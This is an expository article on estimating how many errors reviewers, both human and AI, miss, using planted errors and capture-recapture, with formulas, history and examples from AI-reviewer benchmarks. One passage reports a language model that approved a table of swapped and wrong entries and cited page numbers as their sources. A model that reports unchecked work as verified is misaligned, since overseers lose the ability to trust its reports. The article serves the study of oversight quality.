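# Estimating how many errors reviewers miss with planted errors and capture–recapture

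## What a miss rate is and the two ways to estimate it

A reviewer reads a long document and reports 19 errors. Nobody knows whether the document held 20 errors or 200, and the list of 19 would look the same either way. Anyone who checks work without an answer key is in this position: proofreaders, programmers, the referees of scientific papers, and now also the people and AI systems that check what other AI systems write. ("Reviewer" here covers both people and AI systems.)

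Two methods can estimate how many errors a reviewer missed. In the first, someone plants errors in the work, records them, and counts how many the reviewer finds. In the second, two reviewers check the same work independently, and the estimate is calculated from the overlap between their lists of errors. Both methods are decades old and need little arithmetic, but their estimates can be badly wrong when some errors are much easier to find than others.

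### Catch rates, miss rates and false alarms

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share that goes unreported. If the document above held 20 errors, the catch rate was 95% and the miss rate 5%. If it held 200, the catch rate was 9.5% and the miss rate 90.5%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71 of them, so its miss rate on those errors was 29%.

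A false alarm is a report of something that is not an error. If four of the 19 reports are false alarms, the reviewer found only 15 errors, and every calculation has to start from 15.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because people can check each mistake a reviewer flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human annotators checked whether each was real. They had no such list of the mistakes the checker had missed, so the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers and counted how many it flagged. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also measures the two separately, giving AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and three copies with inserted errors to measure misses. The clean copy may still contain natural errors, meaning errors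 that were there before any were planted, so an alarm on it can be right.

The number of errors reported is a poor substitute for either measurement. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers asked AI language models to find errors in short passages, sometimes after telling them how many to expect. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told the correct number, its score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.582 to 0.988, where 1 is perfect, but its score for finding the right errors barely changed, from 0.201 to 0.202.

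A miss rate can also count either errors or items. The miss rate per error is the share of errors that the reviewer overlooks. The miss rate per item is the share of flawed items that the reviewer passes as sound, where an item might be an answer, a document or a cell in a table. The two rates can differ greatly for the same review. Suppose 10 answers out of 100 are flawed, and one of these contains 21 errors while the other nine contain one each. A reviewer who catches every error in the first answer and none in the others has missed 9 errors out of 30, or 30%, but has passed 9 flawed answers out of 10, or 90%. When errors are spread more evenly, the miss rate per item can be the lower of the two, because catching one error is enough to flag an answer that contains three.

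An editor who will correct the text needs the miss rate per error, whereas someone who only accepts or rejects answers needs the rate per item. The rate per item matters, for instance, in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025). The researchers entered ten wrong publication dates in a table of facts about other studies and had a language model check the table. The model confirmed nine of the ten. It also approved 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped, and cited page numbers as the source of the entries. Ten dates are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but a user who relied on that checker would have accepted a table with many errors.

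The miss rate per item also differs from the share of passed items that are flawed. If 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and a reviewer flags 8 of those and passes the other 92 answers, the miss rate per item is 20%, but only about 2% of the passed answers are flawed. The second figure is low mainly because most of the answers were sound.

Miss rates matter to AI developers, who rely on human judgement both to train a system and to decide whether to approve it. In training, people rate a language model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. A flaw that the raters overlook does not lower the rating, so training does nothing to remove it and may make it more common if the flawed answers also read better.

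People check a sample of the output to decide whether to approve it. Suppose they read 1,000 answers and correctly flag 20 as flawed. If they catch 80% of flawed answers, the sample contained 25 flawed answers and they missed 5. If they catch only 20%, it contained 100 and they missed 80. In both cases they would report that 2% of the answers were flawed.

Human reviewers often disagree with one another. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people reviewed the same set of summaries for errors and made 176 and 154 marks, only a minority of which coincided. A mark made by only one of them is either an error the other missed or a false alarm, and nobody can tell which from the marks alone.

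### Why errors already found make a poor test

Natural errors that earlier reviewers found are a biased sample for estimating a miss rate, because people mostly find the easier ones. We could test a new reviewer by giving them the uncorrected documents and counting how many of these errors they catch. The errors would be real, but the test would leave out the ones nobody had noticed, which a miss rate is supposed to count.

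Testing a reviewer on errors that another reviewer has already found can make the miss rate look much too low. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, half easy to spot and half hard. Any reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. A first reviewer will find about 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, so the true catch rate is 50%. If those 50 errors are then used to test a second reviewer of the same ability, that reviewer will catch about 41 of them (90% of 45 plus 10% of 5), or 82%. The test therefore gives a miss rate of 18%, when the true rate is 50%.

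Errors found in other ways, such as a bug that crashed a program a year after its release, are also a biased sample. They got past the original review, so a test containing only these errors would probably be too hard, whereas the test above was too easy. It would also still leave out flaws that never crash anything.

### Planting errors

Planting errors avoids the need for anyone to have found the errors first. Someone other than the reviewer puts, say, 20 errors into the document and records where each one is. The reviewer does not know which errors are planted. If the reviewer catches 10 of the 20, it is reasonable to guess that they also caught about half of the natural errors. If they reported 19 natural errors, that would mean the document had about 38, and about 19 remain. If they had caught only 2 of the 20 planted errors, the same 19 would imply about 190 natural errors. This is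 the seeding estimate. Its full formula and the uncertainty that comes from planting only a few errors need their own section.

The weak point of seeding is its assumption that reviewers catch planted and natural errors at the same rate. Planted errors may be cruder than authors' real mistakes, or hidden where no reviewer would look. The detectability ratio is the catch rate for natural errors divided by the catch rate for planted ones. If the ratio is 1, the planted errors are representative and the seeding estimate is sound. If the reviewer caught half of the planted errors but only a quarter of the natural ones, the ratio is 0.5, and the document contained about 76 natural errors, twice the estimate of 38.

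The central question about this method is whether the ratio is near 1, and people who plant errors today acknowledge that they don't know. Litvak says it is unknown how the 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* cautions that its categories of inserted errors may not match those that occur naturally.

### Comparing two lists

The other method, capture–recapture, uses only the real errors that two readers find. Plus Magazine, a popular mathematics magazine, gives an example in which one reader finds 32 errors, another finds 23, and 16 errors are on both lists. The second reader found 16 of the first reader's 32 errors, which is half. If the second reader catches half of all errors, the 23 on that reader's list are half of the total, so the total is 46. The two readers found 39 different errors (32 plus 23, minus the 16 counted twice), so both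 missed about 7.

The general rule comes from the mathematician George Pólya. Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the argument as follows. Let *e* be the unknown number of errors, and let the two proofreaders catch each error with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first will find about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, the number that both find is about *c* = *pqe*. Multiply *a* by *b* and divide by *c*, and the unknown probabilities cancel:

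*e* ≈ *ab*/*c*

The estimate therefore doesn't require knowing how good either proofreader is. Klazar also proves that, for idealised proofreaders, the estimate's percentage error is almost always small when the number of errors is large. This guarantee is loose. For two readers who each catch half of the errors, it provides no assurance that the estimate is within 20% of the truth until the text contains about 12,900 errors, though the estimate will usually be good with far fewer.

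The harder condition to meet is that *p* should be the same for every error. In the example from Plus Magazine, the first reader's list served the same purpose as a set of planted errors, which was to measure the second reader's catch rate. But the list contains only errors that somebody had already found, so the selection problem returns. In the earlier document with 50 conspicuous and 50 obscure errors, two equally able reviewers find about 50 each, with 41 in common, and the formula gives a total of 61. Together they have found 59 different errors, so only 2 seem to be left, when there are actually 41.

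Differences between the reviewers make the estimate too high instead. Suppose half of the 100 errors are statistical and half grammatical, and a statistician and a copy editor each catch 90% of the errors in their own speciality and 10% of the rest. They again find about 50 each, but now only 9 in common, so the formula gives about 278. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, describes both effects. Two debuggers with different techniques are "fishing in different waters", so their overlap is too small. When some errors are harder for both debuggers to find, the estimate covers "only the easier bugs". Comparing two lists is the simplest form of capture–recapture, a family of methods that wildlife specialists had by then used for many years to estimate animal and fish populations. Some versions, including two in the 1977 report,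 try to allow for unequal detectability, which means that some errors are easier to find than others.

### Where the methods came from

Planted errors have a forerunner in air defence. In February 1952 a laboratory at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, put 28 college students in front of mock radar scopes and had them handle air traffic computed by IBM machines. Marzocco (1956), in *The Story of SDD*, an internal history, tells how this grew into a national training programme. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* traces the programme's principles to these early runs. By 1954 RAND was equipping radar stations in southern California with devices that turned spots on a film into blips on the stations' real scopes. RAND also agreed to train crews for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerised air-defence system then under construction.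 Marzocco describes practice in set exercises, with feedback to the whole crew, rather than a secret check on people during a live watch.

The secret check appears in Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). Weinberg described surveillance systems that insert artificial events during an operator's watch, both to keep the operator alert and to estimate how well the operator is doing. He suggested doing the same with programmers and called it "bebugging". A system would insert errors in a program without telling the programmer where they were, and the rate at which the programmer found them would indicate the rate at which the programmer was finding the unknown errors. Weinberg was mostly interested in training and motivation, because programmers would look harder if they knew for certain that there were errors and that the errors were somebody else's. He also admitted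 that bugs are harder to imitate than aircraft on a radar screen. This is because a planted bug has to be as hard to find as the bugs nobody has found yet, while a false blip only has to look like a real one.

Around 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM developed the idea into a way of counting the errors in a program. M. Hyman proposed the alternative, which uses two debuggers. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, both suggestions first appeared in internal memoranda, and both borrow from wildlife biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, releases them and later checks how many fish in a second catch have tags. In Hyman's method, the bugs the first debugger finds correspond to the tagged fish. Mills's method is like adding marked fish from outside the lake.

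In the report's example, a program has 100 bugs, and one debugger finds 20 of them while another finds 25. If both find 5 of the same bugs, the formula gives exactly 100, but if they share 6, it gives 83. Most of the report is about the statistics of such estimates, and it sets practical doubts aside with the "rash assumption that basically the process works".

Pólya's note on proofreading appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1976. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes the journal's summary of readers' letters about the note. One reader pointed out that Edward Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers used it for vital events such as births and deaths. Another noticed that the formula fails if the two proofreaders find no errors in common, since it then requires division by zero.

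Within a few years, other mathematicians had built a theory of proofreading in which a reader has the same fixed probability of catching each misprint. Tierney (1983) raised a more serious objection in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, arguing that conclusions from such a model can be "extremely misleading" if some misprints are harder to detect than others.

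## Calculating the miss rate and the remaining errors from planted ones

The seeding estimate uses only three counts: the number of planted errors (*t*), the number of errors the reviewer found, both planted and natural (*s*), and the number of planted errors the reviewer found (*c*). The reviewer's catch rate for planted errors is *c*/*t*, and the miss rate is 1 − *c*/*t*.

Let *N* be the unknown number of errors in the document, including the planted ones. Planted errors make up a share *t*/*N* of everything there is to find. If the reviewer finds planted and natural errors equally easily, planted errors should make up about the same share of the reviewer's list:

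*c*/*s* ≈ *t*/*N*

Solving for *N* gives *st*/*c*. Subtracting the planted errors leaves the natural ones:

natural errors ≈ *st*/*c* − *t*

This is the same as dividing the number of natural errors found by the catch rate for planted ones. The reviewer found *s* − *c* natural errors, and

*st*/*c* − *t* = *t*(*s* − *c*)/*c* = (*s* − *c*) ÷ (*c*/*t*)

The example in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also works for planted errors. A program has 80 natural errors, and someone plants 20 more. A debugger then finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted. The estimated total is 25 × 20/6, or about 83, and subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves about 63 natural ones. Dividing the 19 natural errors found by the 30% of planted errors found also gives about 63. The estimate is therefore that about 44 natural errors remain, but the actual number is 61.

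Cameron's (2013) lecture notes, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, give an example with larger numbers. Testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones, so the natural total is about 219/0.73 = 300, and about 81 natural faults remain. The program also still contains the 27 planted faults they missed, and Cameron repeats a standard warning about the risk of leaving them there.

### The urn model and its assumptions

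The usual statistical model for this is an urn. It holds *N* balls, of which *t* are red (the planted errors) and the rest white (the natural ones). Someone draws *s* balls blindfold, without putting any back. The probability that exactly *c* of them are red follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*c*) = C(*t*, *c*) × C(*N* − *t*, *s* − *c*) / C(*N*, *s*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The average number of red balls is *st*/*N*, or 25 × 20/100 = 5 in the example. The debugger caught 6, only one more than the average. Since *c* has to be a whole number, the estimate can't fall between 83 and 100. The table shows how often each result would occur if the total really were 100.

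| Planted errors caught (*c*) | Probability | Estimated total | Estimated natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 167 | 147 |
| 4 | 20% | 125 | 105 |
| 5 | 23% | 100 | 80 |
| 6 | 19% | 83 | 63 |
| 7 | 11% | 71 | 51 |

Even if every assumption held, the estimate would be exactly right less than a quarter of the time. In about 39% of cases it would be further off than either 83 or 125.

The model assumes that red and white balls are equally easy to draw. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Navy, Farr (1983) calls this "an impossible assumption to check", especially late in a program's development, when testers have already removed the easy errors.

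The natural errors don't all have to be equally hard to find, as long as the planted ones have the same mix of difficulty. The 1977 report gives an example with 1,900 natural errors and 100 planted ones. In both groups 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. A debugger finds 40% of the easy errors, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. That comes to 580 errors, 29 of them planted, and 580 × 100/29 is exactly 2,000. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the debugger would have caught 40 of them, and the estimate of natural errors would have dropped from 1,900 to about 1,380. Matching the mix requires knowing it beforehand, which is rarely possible. (Separate estimates for each type of error are an alternative, if there are enough planted errors of each type.)

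The model also assumes that every white ball is a real error. If 4 of the debugger's 19 natural errors were false alarms, the estimate should be 15/0.3 = 50, and 63 is 27% too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about tracing references in computer-checked mathematics, gives the corresponding rule for comparing two lists. If the first list is complete and correct, false entries in the second inflate the estimate by the reciprocal of the second list's precision (the share of its entries that are correct). In the example, the precision for natural errors is 15/19, so the estimate is inflated by a factor of 19/15, or about 1.27.

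The number of natural errors must also stay the same. A debugger who introduces new errors while fixing old ones breaks this assumption, but a reviewer who only reports errors doesn't. Planting an error can also break it, for instance by replacing a sentence that contained a natural one.

The number of errors the reviewer finds, *s*, does not have to be fixed in advance. If each error has the same chance of being caught, the hypergeometric distribution holds for any *s*, and the calculation does not depend on that chance.

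### When the reviewer catches few planted errors or none

The simple formula tends to overestimate, because catching one planted error too few raises the estimate by more than catching one too many lowers it. In the table, catching 4 instead of 5 raises the estimate by 25 errors, while catching 6 lowers it by only 17. If *c* is zero, the estimate is undefined.

The standard correction, which comes from the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

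*N* ≈ (*s* + 1)(*t* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1

For the example, this gives 26 × 21/7 − 1 = 77 errors, of which 57 are natural. That is further from the truth than the simple formula's 63, but the correction is meant to be right on average rather than in each case. Over many repetitions of the example with a true total of 100, the corrected estimates would average almost exactly 100. The simple ones would average about 119, counting *c* as one half whenever it was zero, following the convention in the 1977 report.

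That report recommends the corrected form when the total is above about 50. For smaller totals it still has less bias, but individual estimates can be further off. The correction also stops working when the expected overlap is very small. In one of the report's cases, a program has 20 errors, 5 of them planted, and the debugger finds 4. On average only one of those 4 is planted, and the corrected estimate is about 15% too low.

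When the reviewer catches no planted errors, the corrected formula still produces an estimate. With 20 planted errors, none caught, and 19 natural errors found, it gives 399 natural errors, while the older convention gives 740. Neither estimate means much, because the data can't rule out a catch rate of nearly zero and so set no upper limit on the number of natural errors.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, explain why reasonable formulas can disagree. They work out the probability of every possible total, starting from the assumption that all totals are equally likely. One of the cases they consider fits seeding well: one list has a length fixed in advance, as the planted errors do, and the other comes from a search for everything. In this case Chapman's formula gives approximately the most probable total. The average is higher, because a few very large totals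 remain possible. Their formula for the average number of natural errors missed is

(*t* − *c* + 1)(*s* − *c* + 1)/(*c* − 1)

For the example this is 15 × 20/5 = 60 missed errors, with a standard deviation of about 39. Adding the 19 that the debugger found gives a total of 79 natural errors, which is so close to the true 80 only by luck. The same three counts can therefore give 57, 63 or 79, depending on the formula. The average doesn't exist unless the reviewer catches at least two planted errors, and the standard deviation requires at least three. If the answer depends heavily on the formula, the reviewer caught too few planted errors.

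### How uncertain the estimate is

A single number hides most of this uncertainty, so the estimate needs a range. The easiest way to get one is to start with the catch rate. The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion, and it behaves well in small samples:

[*c* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*c*(*t* − *c*)/*t* + *z*²/4)] / (*t* + *z*²)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The reviewer caught 6 of the 20 planted errors, so the interval for the catch rate runs from 14.5% to 51.9%. Dividing the 19 natural errors the reviewer found by these two rates gives an estimated total of about 37 to 131 natural errors, so about 18 to 112 could remain in the document.

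This range is too narrow because it allows for chance in the planted errors but not in the natural ones. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 30% won't always find exactly 30% of the natural errors, just as they won't always find exactly 6 of 20 planted errors.

The urn model takes both into account. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* replaces the hypergeometric distribution with a bell curve and finds the smallest and largest totals for which the observed *c* would be unsurprising. If *s* and *t* are both 25 and *c* is 4, the estimated total is 156, and the 90% limits are 88 and 328. Even the 50% limits are 121 and 209. If *c* is 7, the estimate is 89 and the 90% limits are 62 and 148. The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one, so the estimate is likely to be further off when it is too low than when it is too high.

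Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both for tests whose size is fixed in advance and for sequential tests, in which the testers decide as they go whether to continue.

One can calculate such limits directly from the hypergeometric distribution, without the bell curve. For a test of fixed size, the usual procedure is to try every possible total number of errors, planted and natural. In the example with 20 planted errors and 25 found, a total is too large if it would give the debugger less than a 2.5% chance of catching 6 or more planted errors, and too small if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of catching 6 or fewer. This leaves totals from 51 to 198, or 31 to 178 natural errors. That range is wider than the 37 to 131 obtained from the catch rate alone.

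All of these ranges assume a detectability ratio of 1, meaning that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the real ones, planting more of the same kind will narrow the range but won't correct the bias.

### How many errors to plant

Twenty planted errors are clearly too few for most purposes. To measure a catch rate of about *p* to within a margin of *d*, with 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly

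*t* ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 96 planted errors. Halving the margin to 5 points requires about 384.

However, a fixed margin in percentage points is a poor target for estimating how many errors remain. The estimated total is the number of natural errors found divided by the catch rate, so its precision depends on how large the margin is relative to that rate. If a reviewer found 19 natural errors, a catch rate between 40% and 60% puts the natural total between about 32 and 48. A catch rate between 10% and 30% has the same margin but puts the total between about 63 and 190. Measuring the catch rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 24 planted errors if the reviewer catches 80% of them, 96 at 50%, and 384 at 20%. The worst reviewers therefore need the largest tests, but they can't be identified before testing.

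Another approach is to set a target for how many planted errors are caught. Farr cites Schick and Wolverton's warning that the expected number should be above 20 for the estimate to be nearly unbiased. With a catch rate of 30%, that means planting at least 67. The graphs in the 1977 report give a lower target. For an estimate of a total of about 150 that is typically off by 30, the expected overlap needs to be about 13. Planting 40 errors and having the debugger continue until they had found 50 would achieve this.

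Repeating the test also helps. In another of the report's examples, a program has 270 errors, 60 of them planted, and a debugger finds 60. The corrected estimate is typically off by 60. Averaging the estimates from three independent tests reduces this to about 35.

If a reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once *m* is larger than about 3/*n*, so catching every planted error shows only that the miss rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing 14% or 15% of errors. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors.

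All of these calculations treat each planted error as a separate piece of evidence. But a reviewer who is tired, or who doesn't know the subject of a particular document, will probably miss several errors in it together. Ten errors in one document then provide less information than ten errors in ten documents. Statisticians handle this by dividing the number of errors by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is now the number of planted errors per document, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a document. It is 0 if errors in the same document are no more likely to be caught or missed together than errors in different ones, and 1 if the reviewer always catches all the errors in a document or none of them.

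Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71 of them. If the 100 results were independent, the 95% interval for its catch rate would be 61% to 79%. If instead each paper contained ten errors and *ρ* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor would be 2.8. The 100 errors would then be equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 55% to 83%.

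The same applies to reviewers. Testing one person on a hundred planted errors can measure that person's catch rate quite well, but it isn't much help in estimating their colleagues' rates. Testing ten people on ten errors each, preferably in different documents, gives a better estimate of a team's average catch rate. Running one AI reviewer ten times on the same 20 errors doesn't produce 200 independent results, since it will mostly have trouble with the same errors each time.

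### When planting more errors adds nothing

Reviewers spend time finding planted errors. In *Estimating the Number of Faults*, a comparison from the University of Hong Kong, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) asked when planting is worth that time. They considered a program that runs for some time and fails whenever it reaches a fault. In the removal design, testers correct each fault when they first find it. In the recapture design, they also replace the fault with a counter that records each time the program would have failed there again. Testers can plant faults at the start of either design.

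When testers remove faults without planting any, a small number of failures could mean that the program has few faults or that it has many faults that seldom cause a failure. Testers can only tell which by checking whether new failures become rarer as testing continues, and early on there is hardly any trend to see. Planted faults help because the testers know how many there are.

For a program with 400 natural faults, Lloyd and colleagues calculated how large the standard error of the removal design would be, which is roughly its typical error:

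| Share of faults found | None planted | 40 planted | 200 planted | 400 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 737 | 139 | 73 | 60 |
| 63% | 54 | 38 | 25 | 21 |
| 83% | 19 | 16 | 13 | 11 |

When testers have found only 18% of the faults, planting 40 reduces the standard error from 737 to 139. The researchers simulated each case 500 times, and the results mostly agreed with the theory. The main exceptions were cases with little testing and few planted faults. With 18% of faults found, 54% of the simulations failed to give a finite estimate when no faults were planted, and 32% failed when 40 were planted.

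Designs with more planted faults do better in the table, but finding 400 planted faults takes effort that testers could have spent finding natural ones. Lloyd and colleagues therefore compared designs with equal total effort, counting every detection equally whether the fault was natural, planted or already known. A little seeding still brought very large gains when testers had found few faults. Once they had found about two thirds, it brought none, because the extra precision only just made up for the effort of the extra detections. By that stage removal was also better than recapture.

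The researchers caution that it may not be realistic to assume that planted and natural errors take equal effort to check. An expert can take an hour to check a reported natural error, while someone with the list of planted errors can recognise one immediately. In that case, seeding would remain worthwhile for longer.

A more basic difference between running a program and reviewing a document is that repeated runs produce a sequence of failures. Late in testing, the falling rate of new failures is enough for an estimate. A reviewer who reads a document once produces only a list of errors, which shows no such trend. The two-thirds result is therefore a reason to limit the number of planted errors when there is other evidence about the catch rate, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a single review.

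## Making, hiding and scoring planted errors

For a seeding estimate, the planted errors must really be errors, they should be about as hard to find as natural ones, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to tell which ones were planted. Someone also has to decide what counts as finding one. Litvak's 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers are a useful example of these choices because Litvak also describes what went wrong.

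### Where the errors come from

Litvak began with a list of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, drawn partly from existing checklists and covering areas such as statistics, measurement and causal claims. Litvak then worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to make ten errors for each paper, spread evenly over the categories. A list like this stops the person planting errors from relying on the same few kinds. But real papers probably don't contain every kind of error equally often. If most natural errors are statistical and reviewers are good at catching those, an even spread will make the estimated miss rate too high.

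Starting from reports of real errors can make the mix of planted errors more realistic. *WebTestPilot* (2026), a study of automated website testing, read a random 10% of 2,043 bug reports and sorted them into types. It then planted bugs of four types, such as a missing button or an action that has no effect, and left out crashes and purely cosmetic faults. The mix still depends on which bugs people noticed and reported.

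Specialists can write the errors by hand. In *SciReview*, a test of AI reviewers, an expert planted a few errors in each research text and explained why each was wrong. OpenAI had people insert bugs into model-written code. Specialists can make mistakes that look natural to other specialists, but the work is slow, and the errors reflect one person's idea of what is easy to overlook.

Planting errors by fixed rules takes much less work. A program can swap an operator or reverse a comparison at thousands of places in a piece of code, and anyone can repeat the procedure exactly. Each copy with one such change is called a mutant. But the faults tend to be simple. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review code that describes computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 9 of 504 mutants but 28 of 504 real errors, which other language models had made while trying to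 write the code correctly.

The detectability ratio here is about 0.96 (94.4% divided by 98.2%). Suppose these reviewers examined code with 1,000 real errors and caught 944. Dividing 944 by the 98.2% catch rate for mutants gives an estimated total of about 961, which implies that the reviewers missed about 17 errors, when they actually missed 56. If reviewers catch nearly everything, a ratio slightly below 1 is enough to make the estimate of missed errors badly wrong.

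A language model can write errors that fit their surroundings, but without constraints it may repeat the same kind of error or fail to follow instructions. *BugGen 2.0* (2026), a system for planting bugs in chip designs, therefore limits the model to rewriting a small piece of code and uses fixed algorithms to choose the location and check the result.

How realistic a model's planted bugs seem depends a lot on how the model is asked to make them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, showed software engineers pairs of bugs, one real and one artificial, and asked which they would be more likely to meet in real work. The engineers tended to choose the real bug when a model had made the artificial one by editing code to introduce a fault. They chose the real bug less often when the model had tried to rewrite a piece of code from scratch and got it wrong. With the best version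 of the rewriting method, they chose the artificial bug 51.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Chen and colleagues then trained models on 13,407 real bug fixes, reversed so that the models learned to turn correct code into faulty code. The engineers chose the models' bugs over real ones in 55.9% of pairs for one model and 61.2% for another, so their idea of a typical bug must differ from the bugs that actually occur. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labelled bugs as real or model-written and were right only 55% of the time.

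Artificial bugs can look real and still differ from real ones in difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' tests, four AI coding agents fixed between 70% and 97% of a standard set of real bugs, but only 17% to 37% of the artificial ones that engineers had found most realistic. The agents may have seen some of the real fixes in training. They were also given a description of each fault, so the tests measured how hard the bugs were to repair, not how hard they were to notice.

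*BugPilot* (2025) collects the bugs that a model introduces by accident while adding a new feature to a program. Their mix of types is closer to that of real bugs. But the model often produces no usable bug, and Chen and colleagues found that each bug took about 2.3 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes), compared with about 17,000 for the simpler of their own two methods.

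The last option is to put real past errors back, for instance by undoing a bug fix. These errors are realistic, but someone found every one of them, so they are a biased sample for the reasons given earlier. Not every later change to a program repairs an error, so *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) keeps only changes that fixed a defect a reviewer could have anticipated. It includes security holes that no ordinary user would notice, but excludes tidying, new features and changes that the maintainers reversed because people complained.

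AI reviewers may also have memorized the fix. Training a model on past bugs and having it write new ones partly avoids this, as long as the test code isn't in the training data. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) trained models on 5,007 bugs that developers had left in finished software, and checked that the training data contained neither the functions to be altered nor the fixes to those functions.

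### Checking that each error is one

If a planted change isn't actually an error, a reviewer who correctly ignores it appears to have missed one. Suppose 20 of 100 planted changes are harmless and the reviewer catches 60 of the other 80. The true catch rate is 75%, but the measured rate is 60%, so the estimated number of natural errors is 25% too high.

Fixed rules often produce changes that aren't errors, because many small changes to a program don't affect what it does. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants behave exactly like the original, while *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites 5% to 20%. One remedy in the second paper is to run each mutant through a larger set of tests than usual and keep it only if it fails at least one.

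A planted change can fail a test without being a real error. Mahmud started with 120 chip designs whose faulty versions had all failed a simulation, but later found that six of those versions had no logical fault and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the AI reviewers' apparent misses (59 of 118). A planted error that nearly every reviewer misses is therefore worth checking again.

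Errors in text usually can't be checked by running a test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers in five stages. A program listed places where an error could go, and a language model wrote the altered text and explained what was wrong with it. A second program rejected changes that broke the formatting or overlapped with another planted error. Another check removed changes that looked like typos or weren't errors, such as replacing a parameter with another permissible value. A program then inserted the remaining errors. The researchers examined 40 of these by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

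*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did better with a narrower aim. It used language models to write errors that undermined one of a paper's main claims, and two researchers agreed that 57 of 58 sampled errors were valid. Litvak spot-checked the psychology errors and revised the set several times, but did not check all 100 by hand against the papers.

An error must also be findable from what the reviewer has. If someone changes the average age of the participants from 34.2 to 36.2 and nothing else in the paper depends on it, no reader could detect the change. Xi and colleagues told the models that each error had to be detectable from the text alone. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, broke the link between a paper's results and its conclusions, which a reader can check without outside knowledge. Their system then updated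 every affected passage, table and caption to match, because a leftover sentence from the original would have turned a flaw in reasoning into a simple contradiction. It left the figures unchanged, which was reasonable for AI reviewers that read only text, but a person looking at the graphs might have noticed the mismatch.

Planted errors can interfere with each other as well as with natural ones. Two errors in the same calculation can cancel out or draw attention to each other. *Tricky²* (2026) instructed a model to add exactly one bug to a program that already contained human ones, and to leave those in place. Xi and colleagues planted only one error per paper, which keeps planted errors from interfering with each other but means that planting 100 errors takes 100 papers.

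### Setting the difficulty

Litvak first planted errors by altering text, but these were too easy, and the AI systems soon found practically all of them. Litvak then deleted text as well, so that a reviewer had to notice something was missing. One paper lost its description of a statistical transformation that the analysis needed, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

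On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, one paper no longer included its statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published the best one, but none of the systems did.

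Making the errors harder made sense for comparing AI systems, since a test that every system passes can't rank them, but it makes the miss rate hard to interpret. If someone keeps revising the errors until reviewers miss about a third of them, the miss rate will be about a third, whatever it is for natural errors. The best system's 29% miss rate therefore depends partly on when Litvak stopped revising.

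Xi and colleagues built this selection into their procedure. After a model wrote an error, a fresh copy of the same model judged whether it was too easy and then tried to find it. They discarded the error if the copy judged it too easy or found it. Of the errors written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39% survived, and of those written by OpenAI's GPT-5, only 7%. The best reviewer, GPT-5, later caught 39.1% of the errors in the final set. That rate is a poor guide to how it would do on the 13,000 or so errors the models originally wrote, let alone on natural ones.

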